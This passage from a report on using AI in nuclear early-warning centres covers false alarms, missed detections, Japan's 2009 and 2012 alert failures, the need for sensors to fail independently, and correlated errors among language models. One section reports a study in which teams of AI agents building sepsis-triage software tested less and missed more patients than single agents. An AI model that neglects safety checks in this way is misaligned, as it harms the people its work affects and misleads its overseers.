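The division was less clear in later work. Experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, suggested that false alarms do more harm than misses, because false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance while misses lowered only reliance. Researchers who tested aids that were right 55 to 100 per cent of the time found that each kind of error affected both compliance and reliance, though unequally.

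Engineers often set alarm thresholds low to avoid misses, but the many false alarms that result can make operators respond more slowly or not at all. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf" phenomenon. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some driving simulator studies found that false alarms made drivers comply less, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

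A warning crew sees false alarms all the time and almost never sees a miss, so it can learn from experience to distrust alarms but gets little reason to distrust the absence of one. If AI removes most of the false alarms, crews will probably take the remaining alarms more seriously. They will probably also look at the raw data less when the software raises no alarm, and so make more omission errors.

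An inspector can measure both compliance and reliance. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports both for people who searched X-ray images of bags with an automated aid. Compliance was the percentage of the aid's "target present" verdicts that people accepted, and reliance was the same percentage for its "target absent" verdicts. A high reliance score doesn't prove that people rely on the aid too much, because they may have looked for themselves and agreed. Inspectors learn more from the targets that the aid missed, by comparing how often people find them with and without the aid.

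### Long watches and rare targets

People miss things even without a machine to rely on. During the Second World War, radar operators seemed to miss submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each later one. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse in this way.

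Mackworth's volunteers had something to report every two or three minutes. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage, and varied how often a tool appeared. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

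Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that people in such experiments fall into a rhythm of answering "no" and press the key too quickly. When participants were allowed to correct their last answer, the extra misses disappeared. Such slips cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in slower work by experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. Those six knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful.

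Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people who rarely see a target mostly become more reluctant to report one. They raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets, the pattern Skinner and Giesbrecht associate with caution. More practice at recognising missiles would therefore help a warning crew less than reminders that missiles do appear.

Nobody knows how much worse the effect becomes when targets are as rare as a nuclear attack. An experiment with 20 targets at a rate of 1 in 10 million would need 200 million images. Warning crews do see ordinary missile launches, so the part of their work most like these experiments is searching for real launches among false tracks. Roughly one track in 1,200 is a real launch, according to the Space Force's figures.

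### Searching with a computer's help

Software can find targets that tired people overlook, but people may then overlook what the software misses. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses operators who fail to react in such cases. In an earlier experiment by members of the same group, 20 mammogram readers judged 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, using software that marked suspicious areas, and another 19 readers judged the same cases without it. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. The readers with the software found fewer cancers on average, and the difference was largest for the cancers the software had failed to mark. The software was far less accurate on these cases than in normal use, so the experiment doesn't show whether it does harm overall.

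The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI sorted the images by risk, and in most cases one radiologist then read them instead of two. The trial counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Using AI and one fewer radiologist in most cases therefore did not lead to noticeably more misses. But the hospitals could establish this only because missed cancers grow and patients come back. They also had hundreds of cancers to count, while a warning centre has no attacks to count.

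*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people looked for mines in sonar images, using software designed to miss as few as possible. The software's false alarm rate was lower in one part of the experiment than in another. People who did not know that the rate had changed became more or less ready to report a mine as it changed. Those who knew stayed more consistent and trusted the software more. At the higher rate, people were worse at telling mines from other objects than they were without software. Warning crews should therefore be told about every change to the software's threshold before their next shift.

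Making people personally responsible may also help. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt accountable for the outcome made fewer errors of omission and commission, while merely following a procedure did not reduce these errors. A centre could apply this by making one officer on each shift responsible for looking for misses.

### Comparing the log with known launches

The easiest way to find misses is to compare the system's log with launches the centre knows about from other sources. There are now more than 250 orbital launches a year, and governments usually announce these and many missile tests in advance to keep ships and aircraft away. By the rule of thumb used earlier, if the system detected all 250 launches in a year, its miss rate for such launches is probably below about 1.2 per cent. Four years without a miss would lower that limit to 0.3 per cent.

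The comparison is fair only if the software and the crew had no advance notice of the launch. Space rockets are also large and bright and leave from known sites, so detecting all of them is weak evidence that either would detect a small missile from an unexpected place.

An ally's log can reveal missed detections that public announcements would not. On 5 June 2022 Japan's defence minister announced that North Korea had fired "at least" six missiles, a sensible way to report an uncertain count, while South Korea announced eight. Jeong reports in *Japan Revises North Korea Missile Launch Count* that Japan corrected its figure to eight five days later. The two extra missiles had apparently flown very low and for a short time, which made them hard to detect from Japan.

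Japan had made the opposite mistake in October 2021, when it announced two missiles although the United States and South Korea reported only one. Takahashi explains in *Tokyo retracts claim North Korea test-launched two ballistic missiles on 19 October* that a radar had picked up a man-made object in space. The defence ministry mentioned that the radar's capability had recently improved, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Ryu reports in *Japan Corrects Number of Ballistic Missiles Launched by North Korea* that Japan then became cautious about giving exact numbers. In January 2022 it announced "at least one" missile and raised the count to two two days later.

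Analysts can use two independent logs to estimate how many launches both systems missed. Suppose one system logs 90 launches, another logs 80, and 72 appear in both. The first system caught 72 of the second's 80, or 90 per cent. If it caught the same share of all launches, there were 100 in total. Together the systems logged 98, so both missed an estimated two. If both tend to miss the same kind of launch, such as low-flying missiles, the real number missed is higher.

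### Sampling what the software discarded

The log contains only the tracks the software kept. To find real launches among the tracks it discarded, staff have to review those by hand. They will rarely have time to review them all, so they draw a random sample.

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 discarded tracks and find no real launch. If a share q of all discarded tracks were real, the chance of drawing 3,000 without a single real one would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives q ≈ 0.001, so at 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about one discarded track in 1,000 was real. If the software discards a million tracks a year, this limit still allows up to about 1,000 missed launches a year.

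A single miss is almost impossible to find by checking a small random sample of discarded tracks. If one real launch is among a million discarded tracks, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, staff would have to review 950,000 tracks.

By the Space Force's own figures, its new track software would discard about 62,000 tracks a year, and about 65 real events would occur. Even if a check of 3,000 discarded tracks found no real events, the software could still have discarded about 60 of the 65. A comparison with known launches would reveal a failure on that scale within weeks, so a centre needs both methods.

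Reviewers also make mistakes, especially because real launches would be very rare among the discarded tracks. If they recognise only 70 per cent of real launches, reviewing 3,000 tracks gives as much evidence as reviewing about 2,100 without error, and the upper limit rises from 1,000 to about 1,400 misses per million discarded tracks.

Staff can use their time better by dividing the dismissed tracks by score. Most misses will probably have scores just below the threshold, so it makes sense to review many of those tracks, or all of them if there are few enough. Staff should still sample tracks with much lower scores, because a kind of missile that the developers never considered could be among them.

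### Watching for blind sensors

Neither method finds a launch that no sensor recorded, and a sensor that has stopped working produces the same empty screen as a working sensor when there is no launch. Engineers can test a radar by checking that it detects satellites in known orbits, and an infrared satellite by checking it against stars of known brightness. These tests give better evidence that a sensor can still detect launches than a message that it is switched on.

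The harmless events a sensor routinely picks up can also help show whether it is working. If it normally picks up 20 an hour at random, an hour with none would happen by chance about once in 500 million hours, so the crew should suspect a fault long before the hour is up. If it normally picks up three an hour, an empty hour happens by chance 5 per cent of the time, and the crew has to wait longer to be sure. The centre has to count these events before the AI filters them out, or the crew loses this evidence.

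The interval between checks matters as much as their quality. If a sensor fails unnoticed once a year and the centre tests it once a day, the sensor will be blind for about 12 hours a year on average. That is 0.14 per cent of the time, more than the 0.1 per cent of attacks that the detector in the invented example would miss. Hourly testing would cut the average blind period to 30 minutes.

### Inserting artificial targets

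Airports face the same difficulty, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many X-ray machines therefore occasionally add images of weapons to pictures of real bags. Afterwards, the machine notifies the screener that the weapon was artificial and records whether the screener found it. Because the airport knows which pictures contain an added weapon, it can tell which ones each screener missed.

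A warning centre can do the same with recorded launches or simulated missile tracks, provided it keeps them away from the live warning network. Inserting them before the software's filter tests the whole chain. If 100 artificial tracks go in, 95 reach the screen and the crew reports 80, the software has missed five and the crew 15. Better training or shorter watches would then help more than better software.

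The sample size limits the precision of such a test. If a crew finds 90 targets out of 100, its true hit rate could be from about 83 to 94 per cent. Frequent artificial targets make targets less rare, which should help the crew notice real ones but also raises its score above what it would be on an ordinary night. Evans and colleagues avoided this by spreading their cases over nine months. A centre can use frequent targets on a training console to keep the crew alert and rare ones during normal shifts to measure its hit rate.

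Crews may also learn to recognise the artificial tracks, in which case the hit rate will measure how well they spot the test. Staff can check for this by comparing the crew's results on artificial tracks with its results on real launches of the same type. As with the detector, a high score on simulated attacks does not show that the crew would detect a new kind of attack.

### Japan's false alarm of 2009 and late announcement of 2012

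After a false alarm, people may demand so much confirmation that they report a real launch too late. Japan is often cited as an example.

In April 2009 Japan expected North Korea to launch a rocket over its territory. On 4 April, the day before the real launch, Japanese officials twice mistakenly reported a launch. The first error began when a computer fault sent e-mails about a launch to about 900 military personnel, according to Observing Japan's *Drowning in noise* (2009), citing the newspaper *Yomiuri*. One of them, an officer in Akita, told the local authorities.

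The second error reached the whole country. A radar in Chiba, near Tokyo, had picked up "some kind of wake", and an air force officer mistook the report for data from American warning satellites. At 12:16 the government used Em-Net, its emergency network for local authorities and the media, to announce a launch. It withdrew the announcement five minutes later, according to Computerwoche's *Humans prove weak link in Japanese warning network*.

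The satellites had shown no launch, according to Japanese media reports cited by Voice of America. Staff could have found this out quickly, because an alarm normally sounded when American satellite data arrived, and they could also have looked at a computer system the two countries shared. The defence ministry's report blamed a series of human errors and called for more thorough verification, according to The Japan Times' *Rocket false alarm was human error* (2009).

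In March 2012, before another North Korean launch, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2012) promised to inform the public immediately. On 13 April, the announcement came about 40 minutes late (The Japan Times, *Noda vows quick info on North Korean rocket*, 2012). Chief Cabinet Secretary Osamu Fujimura described the morning's events to reporters (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2012).

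| Time on 13 April 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 7:40 | North Korea launches the rocket, and Japan's defence ministry receives the American satellite warning |
| About 7:41 | The rocket disappears from radar, some 80 seconds after launch |
| 7:42 | Fujimura hears informally about a launch |
| About 7:50 | Japan learns that US forces have lost the rocket from radar |
| 8:03 | Em-Net carries a message that Japan has not confirmed a launch |
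| 8:16 | The defence ministry formally passes the satellite data to the prime minister's office |
| About 8:20 | The government announces the launch |
| About 10:30 | The government confirms which rocket it was, because the launch pad is now empty |

The extra confirmation contributed to the delay. Fujimura said the government required a double check because of "our experience three years ago" and had assumed the satellite warning could be wrong. An analyst at the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2012) also attributed the delay to excessive caution after earlier mistaken announcements.

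But the lesson Fujimura drew did not fit the 2009 error. The satellites had been right then, but staff had mistaken a radar report for satellite data. A quick check of the report's source would have prevented that. In 2012 the satellite warning was genuine, but the government waited for a second sensor to confirm it. The rocket had failed so early that the radars could provide little extra evidence, however long officials waited. Fujimura first said that final confirmation by other means was still incomplete, but later that day he said that radar in Japan had also detected a launch.

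The double check was one of several causes. The satellite warning could also have come from a short-range missile or an engine test on the ground, so officials wanted to know what had caused it before making an announcement. According to Fujimura, defence officials at the prime minister's office had reported that no radar showed anything flying towards Japan, which made the matter less urgent. Information also moved slowly inside the government, and the formal report reached the prime minister's office 34 minutes after Fujimura had heard the news informally. This problem predated the 2009 false alarm. In 2003, critics complained that word of a North Korean launch had not reached senior officials promptly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Laxity About Korean Missile Upsets Japanese*.

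An official review, which Fujimura summarised on 26 April, found that the government needed to improve how it shared information and when it informed the public. When North Korea launched again in December, the public alert went out six minutes after lift-off, according to a log by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2012). The rocket passed over Okinawa about six minutes later. With a 40-minute delay, the alert would have come almost half an hour after the rocket had passed. Fujimura had argued in April that an alert would have gone out at once if the rocket had been heading for Japan. The December launch gives this some support, but that rocket kept flying, so the radars had much more to track.

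The December log also records a failure in the last step, warning the public. In the city of Itoman, a wrong setting kept the outdoor loudspeakers from broadcasting the launch alert automatically. Staff broadcast it by hand over another system and fixed the setting before the second alert.

A centre could avoid a delay like that of April 2012 by putting a time limit on the second check. When the limit expires, the duty officer reports the first sensor's detection as unconfirmed. The 8:03 message mentioned the lack of confirmation but not the detection. A faster report would still have to be accurate, and Japan has continued to find that difficult. In April 2023 the government issued an alert about 30 minutes after a launch and later had to correct it, according to Asia News Network's *Concerns remain about Japan's emergency warning system*.

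### How much a missed attack matters

People can die when a public alert comes too late for them to take shelter. For a nuclear force, the harm from a missed attack depends mainly on what would survive it. A country with 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea and 400 on land would still have the 1,000 at sea if it missed an attack that destroyed its land-based weapons. If a second country had 200 warheads, all at bases the attacker could find, an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 20, and missile defences might stop some of those.

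This difference helps explain China's interest in fast warning. Richter and Tom point to a 2015 white paper in which China prioritized early warning and rapid response so that more of its nuclear force would survive.

Weapons that survive an attack are useful only if someone can order their use. An attack could destroy many of the command posts, so even a country with secure submarines could lose a great deal by failing to detect it. Timely warning would allow leaders to evacuate and command aircraft to take off, and neither step requires a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

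It also matters whether an attacker can predict the miss. A detector that misses one attack in 1,000 at random gives an attacker no reason to strike, because the defender would almost certainly see the attack. A weakness that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is far more dangerous, even if the average miss rate is the same. A country with vulnerable forces should therefore look hardest for types of launch that its system tends to miss.

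Richter and Tom note that cruise missiles and bombers are harder to detect than ballistic missiles because they give off much weaker heat. They quote a Chinese analyst who says that people cannot keep up with the growing number of satellite images used to track stealth aircraft. AI could help to search those images. Richter and Tom think that China wants to detect such weapons mainly for air and missile defence, and not to fire its own nuclear weapons before an attack lands. If so, China would lose a chance to shoot down a cruise missile that it failed to detect, but the miss would not by itself defeat a plan to launch on warning.

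## Keeping the second source of warning independent

A second source of warning can expose a false alarm or a missed launch only if it does not make the same mistake as the first. The American rule of dual phenomenology depends on this independence. It requires both infrared satellites and ground radars to detect an attack before it counts as confirmed. AI could weaken that safeguard without anyone changing the rule, because software can link sensors, models and people that appear separate.

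### What infrared satellites and radars measure

Infrared satellites measure heat. The think tank CSIS, in *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, reports that the American satellites image the Earth's whole surface every ten seconds, and that their data can identify a missile's type and its speed when the engines stop. Radars time the echoes of their radio pulses to measure an object's distance, direction and speed, whether or not it is hot. Few harmless events fool both kinds of sensor. For example, sunlight on a cloud does not produce a radar echo like a missile's, and a dead rocket body falling out of orbit has no burning engine.

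The satellites can follow a missile only while its engines burn, and radars can track it only once it rises above their horizon, as Sankaran (2019) explains in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*. Because the Earth is curved, a radar can detect an object at an altitude of 100 kilometres from at most about 1,100 kilometres away, and an object at 1,000 kilometres from at most about 3,400 kilometres away. In Blair's schedule for a Russian ICBM, the satellite data arrive at minute one and the radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. The crew therefore waits 9 to 14 minutes for the second source, and for part of that time neither sensor can detect the missile.

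The wait has to be much shorter for missiles from nearby submarines, and some weapons make confirmation even harder. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an air-power think tank, writes that the SBIRS satellites cannot track hypersonic glide vehicles after they separate from their rockets, because the vehicles give off so little heat. A vehicle gliding 50 kilometres up would come over a radar's horizon about 800 kilometres away. At five kilometres per second, it would cover that distance in under three minutes.

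A status board can also overstate coverage. Hayes quotes STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, which rated a sensor system "green" if it covered at least 75 per cent of the threat area. Radar status could therefore be green with up to a quarter of the area uncovered by radar. For the regional network, the instruction also required "stereo" coverage, in which two satellites view the same area from different angles. Stereo coverage locates a missile more precisely and may expose a reflection that only one satellite can detect. But both satellites measure heat and may use the same software, so a second satellite cannot replace a radar.

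Even agreement between satellites and radars cannot rule out a harmless test launch.

### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

A *common-cause failure* is one fault that makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up. *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards*, a note from the safety consultancy Primatech, explains that backup equipment improves reliability only to the extent that designers avoid such shared causes.

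Suppose satellites and radars each raise a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless events. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.001 × 0.001 of events, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each system's false alarms come from a cause that affects both. This shared cause produces joint false alarms in 0.05 × 0.001 of events, or 50 per million. The other errors coincide by chance in (0.95 × 0.001)² of events, or about 0.9 per million, which brings the total to about 51 per million.

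Better sensors would hardly help, because halving all the errors that the two channels do not share would reduce the total only from 51 to about 50. To reduce it substantially, engineers would have to find and remove the shared cause.

A shared cause of error greatly reduces how much a crew should believe a confirmed warning. In the earlier crisis example, 1 event in 10,000 was an attack. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, a warning from both sensors is real about 99 per cent of the time. With the 5 per cent shared cause, it is real about 64 per cent of the time. In the quiet-period example, the shared cause lowers the figure from about 8 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

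Requiring both sensors to report an attack also means missing more attacks than a single sensor would. If each sensor independently misses 5 per cent of attacks, both detect 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, so the rule misses 9.75 per cent. Accepting a report from either sensor misses only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, but produces nearly twice as many false alarms as a single sensor. *Two-out-of-three voting* is a compromise that uses three channels and accepts a warning when any two report it.

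| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | False alarms per million, independent errors | False alarms per million, 5% from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1,999 | 1,949 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 1 | 51 |
| Two out of three | 0.7% | 3 | 53 |

Two-out-of-three voting looks best in the table, but a nuclear warning system has no obvious third sensor. Detectors of nuclear explosions respond only after a warhead has gone off. Blair described a Cold War practice at NORAD that was in effect a two-out-of-three vote, with intelligence as the third channel. If intelligence supported every alarm during a tense week, false alarms in this example would rise from 3 to about 2,000 per million events.

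If one of three sensors fails, the centre needs both of the others to confirm a warning, and misses rise from 0.7 to 9.75 per cent. If one of two fails, the centre cannot confirm any warning. A centre should decide beforehand what its crew may report in each case and how long they should wait for a second sensor, because waiting can delay a correct warning, as it did in Japan in 2012.

A centre cannot prove that two channels are independent just by counting their joint errors. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would need about three million harmless events without a joint false alarm to show that such alarms are rarer than one in a million. At 1,000 ambiguous events a year, that would take 3,000 years. Inspectors therefore have to trace each channel from the sensor to the crew and list everything the two share, including power supplies, communications lines, software, training data and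 staff.

### How AI can join separate channels

The most direct way to lose this independence is to feed both channels into one model, as the Defense Innovation Unit's planned threat software might do. According to ISS Tracker's *Countering missile threats ‘left of launch’* (2026), an official named Sandhoo said it would be critical to process missile-threat data quickly by combining AI and language models with human intelligence and physics models. Merging data can reveal a missile from faint signs in two feeds when neither feed would show it clearly. But a crew that receives only the merged verdict has one source instead of two. If the merging model wrongly reports an attack in 1 event in 20,000, it produces 50 false confirmations per million events, as many as the shared cause in the example. A centre can avoid this by having separate programs assess each feed first, and by not counting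 the merged verdict as confirmation.

Separate models can also learn the same mistakes. Developers might train an infrared model and a radar model on the same simulated attacks, which share assumptions about how many missiles an enemy would fire and from where. Both models could then miss an attack that did not fit those assumptions. If someone had labelled a test launch as an attack in the shared data, both could mistake a similar test for an attack.

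A first alarm can influence how people or software interpret the second source. Suppose that satellites and radars each have a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, but that radar operators who have heard about a satellite alarm accept weaker evidence, which raises their rate to 1 in 50. The satellites and radars would then be wrong together 20 times per million events instead of once. Yet knowing where to look helps the operators find a faint object sooner. The satellite crew can tell them which part of the sky to search without passing on the software's assessment, and the radar software can keep its usual threshold.

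Finally, software may count one detection twice. According to Hayes, the American system sent the same sensor message over several communications paths in case one failed, then removed the duplicates. The 2011 instruction also listed an error called a "double release", in which a regional station reports one missile under two track numbers. If an AI program that summarises incoming reports treated either kind of duplicate as separate detections, the crew would see a false confirmation. Each item in such a summary should therefore name the sensor it came from.

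### How often different AI models make the same mistakes

A second AI model may not give a warning centre an independent opinion. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that different language models make many of the same errors, although these studies tested the models on text and did not test missile-warning software.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choices. Some of this overlap is probably because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of highly accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore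 make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Voting does little to correct shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, so on about 14 per cent the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

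Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. If *k* models have an average error correlation of φ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), their effective number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

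The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Using only the best model from each developer lowered the equivalent number of independent models to 1.9.

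The correct answer in this test was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the model answers counted as errors may have been defensible. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent models. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent people on the same kinds of task. People also seem to share fewer errors than models do in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 questions, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

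Choosing models from different families may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that two models both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They used simple classifiers to read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of classifier, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' individual error rates mattered more than their families.

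That conclusion may not hold when errors are rare. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.05, the formula gives about 51 joint errors per million, the same as in the satellite and radar example. With a correlation of 0.36, it gives 361 per million, nearly all of them due to the correlation. Using models from different families would lower the correlation to 0.26 and the joint errors to 261 per million, a reduction of more than a quarter. These models would still be wrong together about 260 times as often as independent ones.

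No public measurements of this correlation exist for missile-warning software. An infrared model and a radar model work from different data, so they may share fewer errors than language models, which learn from much of the same text. Two models analysing the same infrared feed are closer to the cases in these studies. Any fault in that feed would reach both models, so a second model is a much weaker check than a second sensor.

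### Two people watching one machine

Adding a person does not guarantee an independent check either. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a simulated flight task done by 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

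If the partners had watched independently and each had missed events at the average rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events. But only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve.

One reason for such results is *social loafing*, making less effort in a group than alone. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people to check an automated system in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the system's 144 decisions, while those who believed a partner was also checking averaged 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each had worked as hard as the people working alone, they would have covered about 137.

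People who share the job of checking an automated system can miss more of its failures, but expecting personal feedback can prevent this. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the checking and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and as a team they did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

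Whether the second person can see the first person's result also matters. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated breast X-rays for a hidden letter. Second inspectors showed no loss of effort when they could not see the first inspector's marks. Those who could see the marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. In the last part of that experiment, the marks disappeared and nine targets were left unmarked. Pairs found about six of the nine, while people working alone found about three.

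Two inspectors were therefore better than one even when the second could see the marks. But Cymek also cites an earlier study of people doing several tasks at once, in which the second checkers put in substantially less effort if they could see the first result. Crews are busy during an alarm, so a warning centre has good reason to hide the first result until the second person has recorded a judgement.

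STRATCOM's 2011 instruction required operators at regional stations to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to release a missile report in peacetime. This prevents a single accidental press from releasing a report, but it does not provide a second opinion, because the same person takes both actions and will press twice if they believe a false alarm. According to Hayes, the site commander could reduce the requirement to one action in a crisis.

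### Can extra safeguards make a system less safe?

Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make nuclear facilities less secure. An extra guard can defeat the other safeguards, for example by working for the attacker. Guards may also leave the work to each other, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. In nuclear warning, a government that trusts its double checks too much might become more willing to launch before an attack lands.

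Cymek and colleagues summarise a calculation by Sagan in which each extra person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. If one guard would detect 90 per cent of intruders, and each additional guard lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points, two guards at 75 per cent each would together detect 94 per cent. Five guards at 30 per cent each would together detect only 83 per cent, less than one guard alone.

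The result depends on the assumed loss of effort. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot show how often they occur in practice. In the chemical plant experiment, having a partner lowered each person's checking rate from 78 to 59 per cent, a larger drop than in the calculation, yet the pair together did not check less than one person alone. The two-person experiments described here support Sagan's warning that a second person may add little, but none found that pairs did worse overall, so they do not support the claim that two people are usually less safe than one.

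### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also leave safety problems to each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Each team or single agent had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said the software should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it was impossible to do both.

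Agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview built software that caught a smaller share of sepsis cases when they worked in teams than when they worked alone, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore did not predict how its teams would behave on another.

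Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. The teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it was missing patients and to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender. The study used only Anthropic's models, and another AI model classified what the agents had done.

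The agents had divided up a job, so the study did not test several agents independently checking the same alarm. The study's setup is closer to a warning centre that gives satellite data to one agent, radar data to another and communications checks to a third. Each agent could do its own part correctly without any of them checking whether the whole warning made sense.

### Separate and named duties

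Defenders of redundancy can argue that these failures come from vague duties, not from having a second checker. In the agent study, the most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. Among people, expecting individual feedback restored the benefit of a second checker.

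In a warning centre, one officer could assess the satellite data and another the radar data, each recording a judgement before seeing the other's. A third officer would be responsible for the warning as a whole, including checking whether the two judgements relied on the same software or message. The radar officer may have nothing to assess during the first ten minutes of an ICBM attack. That officer should then report "not yet in view" rather than "no detection", which could be mistaken for evidence against the alarm.

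A named lead can also become a common cause of failure, because a lead who trusts the software too much could overrule two correct judgements at once. In the sepsis task, naming a safety lead without writing down the requirements gave uneven results with two of the five models. The lead in a warning centre should therefore pass on both officers' original judgements with the final assessment, so the next command post can see any disagreement.

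## Designing the display and training the crew

Officers can form independent judgements only if the display allows it and their training has prepared them for it. A centre therefore has to decide what its crews see, in what order, and what they practise. Most experiments on these choices used students or paid volunteers doing short tasks, so the results are a better guide to which design works best than to how often a real crew would make mistakes.

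### Judging before or after the software

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether people should see an AI's answer before or after giving their own. Volunteers chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. In the first experiment, with 159 people, a timer on some rounds set a target of 60 seconds per alien. The results for those rounds were:

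| Procedure | Average score (best medicine = 1, second-best = 0.5) | Seconds per answer | Gave the AI's answer when it was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| AI's answer first | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |
| Random mix of all three | 0.65 | 44 | 65% |

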